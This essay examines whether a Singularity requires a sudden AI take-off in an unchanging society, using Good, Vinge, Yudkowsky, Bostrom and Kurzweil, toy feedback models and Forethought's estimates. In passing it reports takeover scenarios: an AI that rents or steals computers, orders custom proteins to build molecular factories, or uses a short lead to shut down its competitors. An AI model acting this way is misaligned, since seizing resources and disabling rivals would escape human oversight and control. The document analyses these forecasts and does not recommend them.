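# Sudden AI take-off or gradual co-evolution: does the Singularity need a society that stands still?

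## The question and the terms it needs

The technological Singularity is a proposed period in which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster or more deeply than people can follow. In one familiar version, an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, while hospitals, armies, laws and human abilities stay about the same. Critics, including some transhumanists (people who favour using technology to extend human abilities), reply that societies absorbed earlier technologies gradually and that AI will develop alongside everything else, so nobody will be able to say exactly when the transition happened.

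In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to say that the Singularity had arrived. "We're now, like, in the singularity," said Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told economists and bankers much the same (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already objected that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity", as quoted in Shivam's *AI singularity explained* (2026). TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) pointed out that the people in this argument had no shared definition of the term. The older dispute about sudden and gradual change also lacks shared definitions.

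### Take-off and co-evolution

Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. A hard take-off lasts minutes to months, too short for society to respond. A soft take-off lasts years or decades, which gives society time to respond and adjust.

Authors put the boundary between hard and soft take-off in different places. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said a hard take-off might last less than 100 hours, with no obvious precursors, while a soft one would last years, and people might still argue over when it began and ended. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described a hard take-off as lasting minutes, hours or days and counted many months as soft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as Kokotajlo summarises it, has a middle category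 of months or years and reserves "slow" for decades or centuries. An eight-month take-off is therefore hard by the definition above, soft for Sarma and moderate for Bostrom. The distinction matters mainly because it affects what people could do during the take-off. In a soft one, Sarma notes, they may be able to step in if the first systems turn out to have design flaws.

"Hard" and "soft" take-offs are often called "fast" and "slow", which is confusing because a slow take-off can finish at an earlier date than a fast one. If AI systems well short of human level already speed up AI research, progress accelerates sooner and human-level AI arrives sooner. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes this objection and recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or else "hard" and "soft".

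Co-evolution means that AI, other technologies, institutions and human abilities change one another as they develop. Better AI helps engineers design chips that make still better AI possible. Insurers and courts write rules for both, and workers learn skills that change what they ask of the AI. If this process continued until AI became superhuman, the result would be a fluid transition, in which no single moment separates the old society from the new.

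### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and found three main groups among them. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, had already divided the field the same way. His version is useful because it gives each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is the school of Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict dates. Neither claim involves a sudden jump, and a large one would count against the strong claim because it would make the predicted dates wrong.

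The second meaning is a *horizon beyond which prediction fails*. Once minds smarter than ours shape events, the future becomes far stranger than most science fiction. The strong version holds that it becomes wholly unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as such a mind to know what it would do. This is a claim about what we can know, and it would still hold if the world took fifty years to cross the horizon. Bostrom wrote in the 2003 *Transhumanist FAQ* that "unpredictability is logically distinct from abruptness of development" and needs its own argument.

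That leaves the *intelligence explosion*, the statistician I. J. Good's idea of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next faster. The core claim is only that this loop exists. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process keeps growing only if that average is above one. If each improvement leads to 0.8 others, a single improvement yields five in all (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...) and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.2 others, the twentieth round contains about 38 improvements and the process is still growing.

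Even a growing loop can be slow if each round takes a year instead of a day. To conclude that take-off would be sudden, Yudkowsky adds that progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons. Whether progress could be that fast depends on what each round has to include, since training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" one that needs better chip production as well.

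So only the third meaning involves a sudden change, and only in its strong form. The three strong claims also conflict. Extending today's curves past smarter-than-human AI to make forecasts for 2099 contradicts both the horizon school, which rules out such forecasts, and the explosion school, which expects the curve to steepen.

Some writers include speed in the definition of the Singularity. The *Transhumanist FAQ* describes it as a point at which the world might change almost beyond recognition in months, days or even hours. A gradualist who accepts that definition has to say there will be no Singularity. Vinge, who gave the idea its name, treated hard and soft take-offs as two ways it could happen, and Sandberg likewise kept "fast or slow" separate from the meaning of the term. As they use the term, it is coherent to expect a gradual Singularity.

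These meanings help sort the declarations of 2026. Clark was talking mostly about accelerating change, a faster pace for science as a whole. ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered several definitions, including growth beyond human control, the merging of people with machines, the horizon and Good's explosion, and argued that the world had met none of them. Much of his argument is compatible with much of what Clark said.

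### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. The research group behind AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) measures the size of a jump by asking how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. Take two invented scores, each measured once a year:

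- Series A: 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320
- Series B: 10, 12, 14, 38, 40, 42

Series A grows fast without a discontinuity. It doubles every year, so anyone who had noticed the doubling would have predicted the last value. Series B gains 2 points a year, then 24 in one year, then 2 a year again. That jump equals twelve years of earlier progress, so it is a large discontinuity, yet after five years Series B is at 42 and Series A is at 320. AI Impacts gives a real example from computer chess, where one measure of playing strength jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress.

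Whether a change counts as a jump depends on which trend the observer draws. Someone who saw only the 10 and the 20 of Series A and assumed a straight line would expect 30 next, and would report a jump at 40. AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgment in choosing the trend. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output over the last 10,000 years, which fits one ever-steepening curve. On that view, the industrial revolution was continuous with earlier growth, though it looks sudden on a scale of millennia.

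The same essay discusses why some technologies advance in sudden jumps. Guns improved gradually. Early ones were worse than crossbows in several ways, and a long series of small inventions made them better. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a fission chain reaction won't occur until many separate pieces are in place. Powered flight was partly like that, but it also had so few people working on it that one small team could make several breakthroughs in a row. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether general intelligence can be improved step by step, as guns were, or will work only once many pieces are in place, as with nuclear weapons.

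An intelligence explosion is not strictly a discontinuity. AI Impacts notes that each step in the loop would be only a little faster than the last, although a loop that sped up enough would look much like a jump to the people living through it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. In practice, a smooth curve, however steep, gives some warning because slightly weaker systems come first and cause slightly smaller problems, while a jump may give none.

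### Two claims, four combinations

The dispute over the Singularity conflates two claims. The first is that AI capability rises suddenly, either in a jump or along a very steep curve. The second, the static-world assumption, is the stated or implied premise that everything except the leading AI stays roughly the same during take-off.

Whether take-off involves a discontinuity and whether the world changes greatly beforehand are separate questions, but they are easily confused. The introduction to a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, describes a soft take-off both as one without huge jumps and as one in which the world already looks "pretty crazy" by the time AGI arrives. The *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* on Issa Rice's wiki gives the two questions separate columns. But Yudkowsky's row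 has a discontinuity and no big changes to the world beforehand, while Christiano's has big changes and no discontinuity. A reader who knows only these two positions will naturally take them for the two ends of a single scale, although the two questions allow four combinations of answers.

| | The rest of the world stays roughly as it is | The rest of the world changes too |
|---|---|---|
| **AI capability rises suddenly** | One laboratory's system overtakes every human scientist within a week, in a world that otherwise looks like last year's. | Weaker AI has spent a decade remaking factories, medicine and computer security. Then a new method carries one system far ahead within a week, and rival systems react within hours. |
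| **AI capability rises gradually** | AI gets a little better every year for thirty years, but law and habit keep it out of hospitals, courts and factories. | AI gets a little better every year for thirty years, and hospitals, courts, factories and people's skills change with it. |

Yudkowsky belongs in the top left cell. He wrote in 2021 that he mainly expected the economy to go on growing at 5% a year until the moment everybody died. Christiano objects partly to the idea that so little would change beforehand. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects weaker systems to have transformed the world before AGI appears, whereas others picture it appearing in a world much like that of 2018. One could accept Christiano's view and still think that the last stretch will take a week, which is the top right cell. The bottom left cell combines a static world with AI that does not arrive suddenly,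 so neither sudden AI nor a static world implies the other.

A hard take-off does support the static-world assumption in one respect. If take-off lasts three days, no parliament will pass a law and no one will finish a power station in that time, so the assumption is nearly true for slow-moving things. But rival AI systems, software defences and financial markets can all react within hours, and the world on the first of those three days may already differ from today's. A full-stack explosion could not happen in a static world, because building new chip factories is part of the loop.

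The simplest model that Sandberg reviews, which he credits to a sketch by Yudkowsky, shows how much the static assumption can matter. Human intelligence *X* is constant, and machine intelligence grows along a straight line, *Y* = *a* + *bt*. People are poor at telling apart different degrees of less-than-human intelligence, so they notice little until the line reaches the narrow human range, and then they are astonished. If *X* = 100, *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, machines draw level in year 50. If we drop Sandberg's assumption that *X* is fixed and let people gain 1 point a year, through better tools and training or changes to their own biology, machines draw level in year 100. In general, they draw level at *t* = (*X* − *a*)/(*b* − *c*), where *X* is the human starting level and *c* is the yearly human gain, and if *c* is as large as *b* they never do. Real machine progress is not a straight line,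 and human gains may well be tiny next to it, but leaving *c* out of a forecast means assuming it is zero.

### Sudden capability and sudden effects

Sarma insists that take-off speed is the rate at which the AI's intelligence changes, not how fast people see the world around them change. From this he draws the odd conclusion that if designers have given the system goals that fit human values, a hard take-off should disrupt society less than a soft one, because a more intelligent system will act with more knowledge and care. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the system's goals, but the distinction between the two rates is sound without it.

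A sudden gain in capability can have slow effects. An AI that learned overnight to design excellent antibiotics would still need laboratories to make them, patients to test them on and a regulator to approve them. Economists call these complements, meaning whatever AI needs in order to have an effect, such as chips, experiments, factories or permission. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and states, takes more time after approval. Christiano's preferred measure of take-off speed, how quickly world output doubles, reflects both the capability and these delays.

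Gradual gains can also have sudden effects. If a company improves a model a little each month but keeps it in-house for two years, the public gets all of the improvement at once when the model is released. Thresholds work in a similar way. A self-driving lorry that still needs a person in the cab saves almost nothing in wages, but a slightly better one that can drive alone saves the whole wage. Employment figures would then show a break in the trend in a year when the engineers had noticed nothing unusual.

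## What Singularity writers assumed about the rest of the world

Critics accuse Singularity writers of imagining a hard take-off in a society that has otherwise stayed the same. None of the main writers expected society to look the same afterwards, so the criticism can only apply to the years before take-off or to the take-off itself. Their original texts often treat those two periods differently.

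### Good's explosion

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense. A small further increase in cost would get them a baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it its own design and ask it for a larger and far more economical successor. After that, science would develop explosively, meaning far faster than ever before, and medicine would make "giant strides every month". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

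Good gave no figure for how long the machines would take to get from human level to far beyond it, but giant strides every month sound more like a hard take-off than a soft one. Society does change in his essay, though. The end of disease causes overpopulation, and robots designed by the machines put people out of work. The machines therefore have to give political and economic advice to make up for problems that their existence has created. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and he imagined the American and Russian machines meeting at a summit and deciding to merge.

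He said much less about what would change before the first clever machine, except in his fallback plan. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but if it did, the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way for machines to get past it. This is a small and unpleasant version of co-evolution, in which improved people make better AI possible.

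Good's famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, including the design of machines, which sets off the intelligence explosion. Only about four of the paper's nearly sixty pages come under the heading of what these machines would be worth. Most of the rest is about memory, meaning and networks of brain cells. Good did predict that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

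### Vinge's four routes

Critics object to the timing Vinge (1993) proposed in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. We would be in the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

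An AI laboratory was only one of the places where it might start. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence.
- A large computer network might do so together with its users.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

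People are part of what becomes superhuman in every route but the first. Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for work on computer interfaces and networks. He thought it was very likely a much easier route than AI alone, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He expected discoveries in each field to help the other. The internet was advancing fastest of all the projects he discussed, and he thought it might bring about the Singularity first.

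He also expected society to change a good deal beforehand. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small elite did truly productive work. Radical ideas would spread faster. By his estimate, they had taken decades to reach the wider culture in the mid-1960s, but only about eighteen months by 1993. Even his most dramatic image, in which all our artefacts seem to wake up at once, requires people to have first put networked computers into ordinary objects everywhere, which nobody had done in 1993.

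Five years later Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, gave the routes different speeds. He saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" with AI, while amplification might develop slowly and then explode. He expected a very gentle take-off from "Metaman", a scenario named after Gregory Stock's book about people and machines forming a single larger organism. If he had to bet, his first choice would be a very hard take-off, starting in systems made of many small networked parts. His second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Amplification and Metaman tied for third.

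Vinge thought a hard take-off was the most likely outcome, at least in 1998, but he didn't want one. In his 2005 talk he compared it to a natural disaster and recommended trying for a soft take-off through amplification. He thought this might not slow the transition but could let researchers keep up with events and have some control over them.

### Yudkowsky's two stages

Yudkowsky's 1998 account begins with a slow stage called Horizon, which starts when the first transhuman, meaning someone or something beyond human ability in at least one area, begins to complicate history. Progress speeds up, society begins to break down, and people face the threat of war fought with nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). Programmers then spend less than a year writing a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and the second stage, Transcend, may take a fraction of a second. This take-off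 is about as sudden as one can imagine, but it follows a period of upheaval that can last a generation.

However, Yudkowsky thought an early AI could avoid the dangers of Horizon, and in September 1998 he came closer than the other writers here to stating the static-world assumption. He did so in a debate on the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum, collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He thought he could build a transhuman AI within five years, given a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and as much computing power as a human brain. With a substantial fraction of the internet of the time instead, it would probably take ten years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He wrote that humanity already had the resources, even "given no technical improvement whatsoever in any field outside my own".

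This is a claim about what would be enough, not a forecast that other fields would stand still. In the same message, he expected sharp jumps from nanotechnology and quantum computing, but if he was right, AI didn't need those fields. By 2021, he expected the economy to grow normally until the end, and his main forecast no longer included the generation of upheaval.

The debate also covered a calculation from one of Yudkowsky's essays. In it, engineers with "constant, unenhanced minds" double the speed of computers every two years. Equally able AIs that run on the computers they are improving then replace the engineers. The AIs' first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4, computers become infinitely fast after four years. Yudkowsky said he meant this to illustrate positive feedback and didn't consider it a plausible scenario.

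The calculation is still useful for seeing how a static world would affect a take-off. The sum comes to four years only if all the work speeds up along with the thinking. Suppose instead that building and testing chips takes six months of each cycle, however fast the thinking gets. The thinking still adds up to three years at most (1.5 + 0.75 + ...), but ten doublings now take about eight years and twenty take about thirteen. Speed keeps doubling about every six months, which is very fast, but it never becomes infinite. In this example, a static world slows take-off. Someone who expects a hard take-off therefore has to argue either that AI can do without factories and experiments, or that these will speed up too.

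### Bostrom's pair of technologies

In 1998, Bostrom thought superintelligence and mature nanotechnology mattered more than any other future technologies, and that whichever came first would fairly soon lead to the other.

A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology could also lead to superintelligence, because it would let engineers build computers more powerful than a brain. They could then try to grow intelligence with neural networks or genetic algorithms, which he guessed might succeed within a few years. If that failed, they could scan outstanding human brains and run the copies at high speed. If neither method worked, the Singularity would be delayed.

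He also considered what each technology would do alone. Nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress but no Singularity, because complicated machines would still be hard to design, and factories would presumably take several years to start making most things with nanotechnology. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still produce a Singularity. Important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if we count thought and experience among them, although nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

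Bostrom didn't assume that other technologies would stand still, but his sketch includes almost nothing about laws, firms or ordinary people. The social factor that mattered most to him was the values of the first superintelligence's creators, because those values might decide everything afterwards.

### Kurzweil's merger

In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), Yudkowsky, a member of the online audience, asked Kurzweil how he could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 but no Singularity until the 2040s. If you expect a hard take-off, those two dates should be almost the same. Kurzweil replied that a machine able to pass for human in conversation wouldn't change history immediately. That would take further growth in computing, many more such machines and their combination with nanotechnology. He described the Singularity as the result of "many intersecting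 revolutions".

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, names three of these revolutions: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him includes AI. Kurzweil describes co-evolution, in which people change along with the machines. He told the 2002 audience that we would begin by putting billions of tiny robots into the capillaries of our brains, and would eventually evolve into the machines. The subtitle of his 2024 book is *When We Merge with AI*. He argued that people who merged with the technology could keep up with it, so they would see no break. In 2005 Vinge listed Kurzweil's book among the examples of a soft take-off.

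Kurzweil's forecast depends on other technologies changing. Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how he gets his smooth curve in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the historical assumptions behind AI predictions. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, growing rapidly and then levelling off. A new technology then takes over with a steeper S-curve, and together the curves add up to exponential growth. If no successor appeared, growth would stop at the top of the current curve.

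*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) discusses the formula behind this. Let *V* be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *aW*. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, so d*W*/d*t* = *bV*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, so both grow exponentially but, unlike in Yudkowsky's illustration, never become infinite.

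The formula has no term for laws, public opinion or firms' willingness to invest. Kurzweil thought it didn't need one, because two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the trend. He compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. I don't find this convincing as evidence about regulation.

The wars and the Depression were not attempts to stop computing. Gardner Dozois, the magazine editor who hosted the 2002 chat, pointed out that the Second World War sped technology up. Kurzweil conceded that a totalitarian government in control of technology would slow it down.

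### Where the charge holds

The table uses the four combinations of sudden or gradual AI with a static or changing world.

| Writer | Combination | Does the charge hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Sudden AI, changing world | In part. He describes large social effects but little change beforehand. |
| Vinge | Sudden AI, changing world; his gentler routes are gradual | In part. He expects a hard take-off, but in a society that automation and networks have already changed. |
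| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Sudden AI, with either a changing or a static world | In part. A generation of upheaval may come first, but AI doesn't need it. |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Sudden AI, static world | Yes. |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Sudden AI, changing technology, institutions mostly absent | In part. |
| Kurzweil | Gradual AI, changing world | No. |

The critics' claim about speed is therefore better supported than their claim that Singularity writers assumed an unchanged society. Only one row in the table fits both claims, and it dates from decades after the transhumanists' first replies.

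A better criticism is that these writers let society change but give it very little influence over what happens. Vinge argued in 1993 that a government that banned superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else got them first, because every advance in automation brings a large economic or military advantage. Fisher and Severini count this competitive drive as one of three mechanisms in his essay, alongside accelerating progress and the intelligence explosion. They find a similar view of technology as unstoppable in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They add that this belief can help make itself true, since companies and states that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first.

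In Fisher and Severini's simple model, new ideas compete with bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster than people can clear them, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if new ideas outpace bottlenecks by a growing margin, a Singularity follows. On this model, a Singularity needs the rest of the economy to keep changing, because one stagnant industry can hold back all the industries that depend on it.

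Sceptics can leave society out too. Theodore Modis, who thinks Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for endless exponential growth, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and rising. Modis had warned that his forecast was only notional, but its error shows how little we can learn from a fitted curve about what people will later want to do with a technology.

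### When the objection appeared

Vinge first used the term "singularity" in this sense at an AI conference in 1982. He recalled in 1998 that someone in the audience thought the gentle version, in which people and their machines form a larger intelligence, had happened centuries ago.

The earliest clear written statements of the co-evolution objection seem to date from September 1998, in the debate among Finney and colleagues. On 16 September Michael Lorrey argued that if approaching the Singularity makes us more intelligent, we will also be able to see further ahead, so the horizon would keep moving and nobody would ever reach it. Two days later Damien Sullivan objected to Yudkowsky's "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers use each chip to design a faster one, so the minds behind Moore's law (the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip) have had better and better help. Sullivan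 saw no reason why the next step should be explosive when the earlier ones had been merely exponential. Both men were describing co-evolution, though neither used the word. Max More and Anders Sandberg published related objections about economies and the spread of technology in the same year.

In the same debate, Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people rushing ahead, some hanging back and others trying to hold everyone together. The economist Robin Hanson answered that growth had long worked this way, because there had always been more ideas than people could put to use.

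Vinge replied on 19 September and accepted part of the point about the moving horizon. He agreed that someone who became more than human might well cope easily with the change. But he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and he doubted that a person could go through it and remain the same person. He wrote that you could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but that the change is so large that "horizon" seemed to him the wrong word.

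## The case for a sudden transition

Vinge compared the coming change to the step from chimpanzee to human. That step is also central to the most detailed defence of a hard take-off, by Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what returns an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and he expected them to be large. His paper and Forethought's work of 2025 together give an argument with four steps:

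- AI research is a task that AI can do.
- A company with one good AI researcher can run thousands of copies, each thinking faster than a person.
- These copies can improve their own software with little help from the outside world.
- The first developer to reach this stage can therefore pull far ahead before anyone else adapts.

### What more intelligence buys

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that each gain in intelligence was not much harder than the last. If it had been, the later steps in human ancestry should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, but getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is also only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution made these gains by trial and error, a process that did not improve as brains did. AIs doing AI research would get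 better at it as they became more intelligent, so he expects them to make further gains faster and faster.

One objection is that much of the human advantage comes from language, which lets knowledge build up over generations. A species can cross that threshold only once, so a cleverer machine might gain much less over us than we gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replies that humans are such a young species that we have probably not crossed every important threshold. For example, AIs could copy whole skills to one another, while people need years of schooling. This reply is reasonable, but it only makes further large gains plausible. Human evolution is a single case, and he concedes that we can infer very little from it about the size of the returns.

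The argument about copying is easier to quantify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, estimates that the cost of running an AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If these trends hold and AI starts out doing 1% as much research as people do, it will do about a quarter as much as people after one year and nearly six times as much after two.

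However, these trends depend in large part on an industry that keeps making and installing chips. By the same estimates, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold each year, while better algorithms make training about three times as efficient.

### Which parts of the loop are slow

Yudkowsky returns to the nuclear chain reaction to show that the speed of a feedback loop depends on its slowest necessary part. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because it needed the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late to keep the average above one. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

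In an intelligence explosion, software improvements are like the neutrons that nuclear fission releases immediately, and new chip factories are like the neutrons released later. The feedback loop can run at the speed of software only if better software is enough to sustain it.

Yudkowsky expects software to be enough for a sudden transition. An AI choosing among investments would prefer those with quick returns, because it could reinvest the gains. An improvement of 0.1% an hour compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year, which makes it a far better investment than a factory that multiplies output a hundredfold in the same time. He therefore expects an AI to rewrite its code and rent or steal existing computers before it waits for new chips.

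Yudkowsky also considers whether fast thinkers would have to wait for slow instruments. Doubling the speed of every astronomer's thoughts would do little to speed up astronomy, because astronomers would still have to wait for telescope time. But most laboratories close overnight so that their staff can sleep, which suggests that people's thinking limits them more than their equipment does. If equipment did become the limit, investment would shift to equipment. He grants that building it would still take time, and that this delay might prevent the fastest kind of take-off.

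He proposed biology as the way out. An AI that could predict how proteins fold might order custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and use them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of a great many proteins, but no such factories have followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold was a specialised tool and not a general intelligence, but it does suggest that getting from prediction to factory takes more work than he allowed for.

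### A simple model of the loop

Yudkowsky's sum of ever-shorter doublings, which he repeated in 2013, leaves out an important question: how much harder each improvement is than the last.

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers. Let *I* be the total amount of research that anyone has done so far. Suppose that

*A* = *I*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the return to research. If *r* = 2, doubling the total amount of research makes the software four times as good. If *r* = 0.5, it takes four times as much research to make the software twice as good. Once AI does all the research, the total grows at a rate equal to the level of the software:

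d*I*/d*t* = *A*

To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the software also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Infinitely many doublings would take 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must fail before then. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the first three take 12, 24 and 48 months. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential.

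Research also needs complements. Suppose AI researchers have to test their ideas on a fixed number of computers. Twice as many researchers will then do less than twice as much useful research, because they have to share the machines. We can write this as

d*I*/d*t* = *A*^*a*

where *a* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that the shortage matters more. Each doubling now takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last. The loop accelerates only if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. With *r* = 2 and *a* = 0.4 the product is 0.8, so it slows down.

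| Returns and complements | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2, no complement needed | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 40 months |
| *r* = 1, no complement needed | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| *r* = 2, fixed complement (*a* = 0.4) | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 | about 14 years |
| *r* = 0.5, no complement needed | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |

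The top and third rows have the same returns to research and differ only in whether the AI can make full use of its extra researchers.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, develop a more careful version of this model. They begin with AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and they hold compute fixed from then on. They cap software efficiency at between a million and ten million billion times its starting level, and they assume that returns to research fall as software approaches the cap.

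Thirty systems thinking at thirty times human speed do 900 times as much thinking as the person they replace. Yet Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software progress would become only eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. In the simple model, that corresponds to an *a* of about 0.3, since 900^0.3 is a little under 8. They expect a severe shortage of complements even in an explosion that needs only software.

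Their own parameter for returns, which they also call *r*, is equivalent to the product *r* × *a* here. They let it range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and so put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up at about 60%. Their results for the amount of AI progress, measured in years at recent rates, are:

| Progress packed into the period | Within a year | Within four months |
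|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, came out roughly three years before ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI. They call their analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact figures.

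Much of the speed in these results comes from the initial speed-up, not from the feedback loop. The results are based on attributing half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. An eightfold speed-up therefore produces eight years of software progress in one year, which is equivalent to four years of overall AI progress. That would be true even if *r* × *a* were exactly 1 and nothing accelerated afterwards.

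A product of 1.2 speeds up progress only modestly. With *r* = 3 and *a* = 0.4, the first three doublings take 12, 11.5 and 10.9 months, and ten doublings take about eight years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI either to stall or to enter a fast explosion, with few cases in between, but Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is one of those cases.

The initial speed-up may also be less sudden than in Davidson and Houlden's main version, in which the AI arrives fully able to do the job, because weaker systems would probably provide part of the speed-up earlier. They tested a version with a gradual build-up, and their broad conclusion still held. Their estimates therefore support a very fast transition, possibly lasting only months, better than they support one lasting days or hours, as some Singularity writers described.

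### How one developer could pull ahead

Fast progress alone doesn't put one developer far ahead, because rivals may be progressing just as fast. How a lead changes depends on whether the loop accelerates.

If two developers are a month apart, both with *r* = 2 and no need for complements, the leader's software is about 5% better at the start. It is four times as good a month before the leader reaches the 41-month limit, and nearly thirty times as good a week before, though the rival is still only a month behind. If growth is exponential instead, with a doubling every year, a month's lead always means software that is about 6% better. In the version with a fixed complement, the advantage starts at 6% and has shrunk to 3% after ten doublings.

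Yudkowsky likewise argues that a seven-day lead might let an AI shut down or restrict all its competitors, if the final rise in AI capability is steep enough.

The calculation assumes that the rival can't copy the leader's discoveries. Yudkowsky illustrates copying with China's economy, which was growing at about 8% a year while Australia's grew at about 3%, because a country that is behind can import knowledge more easily than it can invent it. His contrasting case is our ancestors, who kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their improved genes never reached the chimpanzees. One project pulls ahead only if improvements in AI are more like those genes than like industrial knowledge in how easily they spread.

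Whether a single project would win was a central issue in Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner, mainly because he expected very large returns. He also thought AI designs were so different that one project could make little use of another's improvements. That reason has weakened since 2013, because the leading developers now build broadly similar neural networks. Secrecy could still protect a lead, but it would have to last as long as the take-off.

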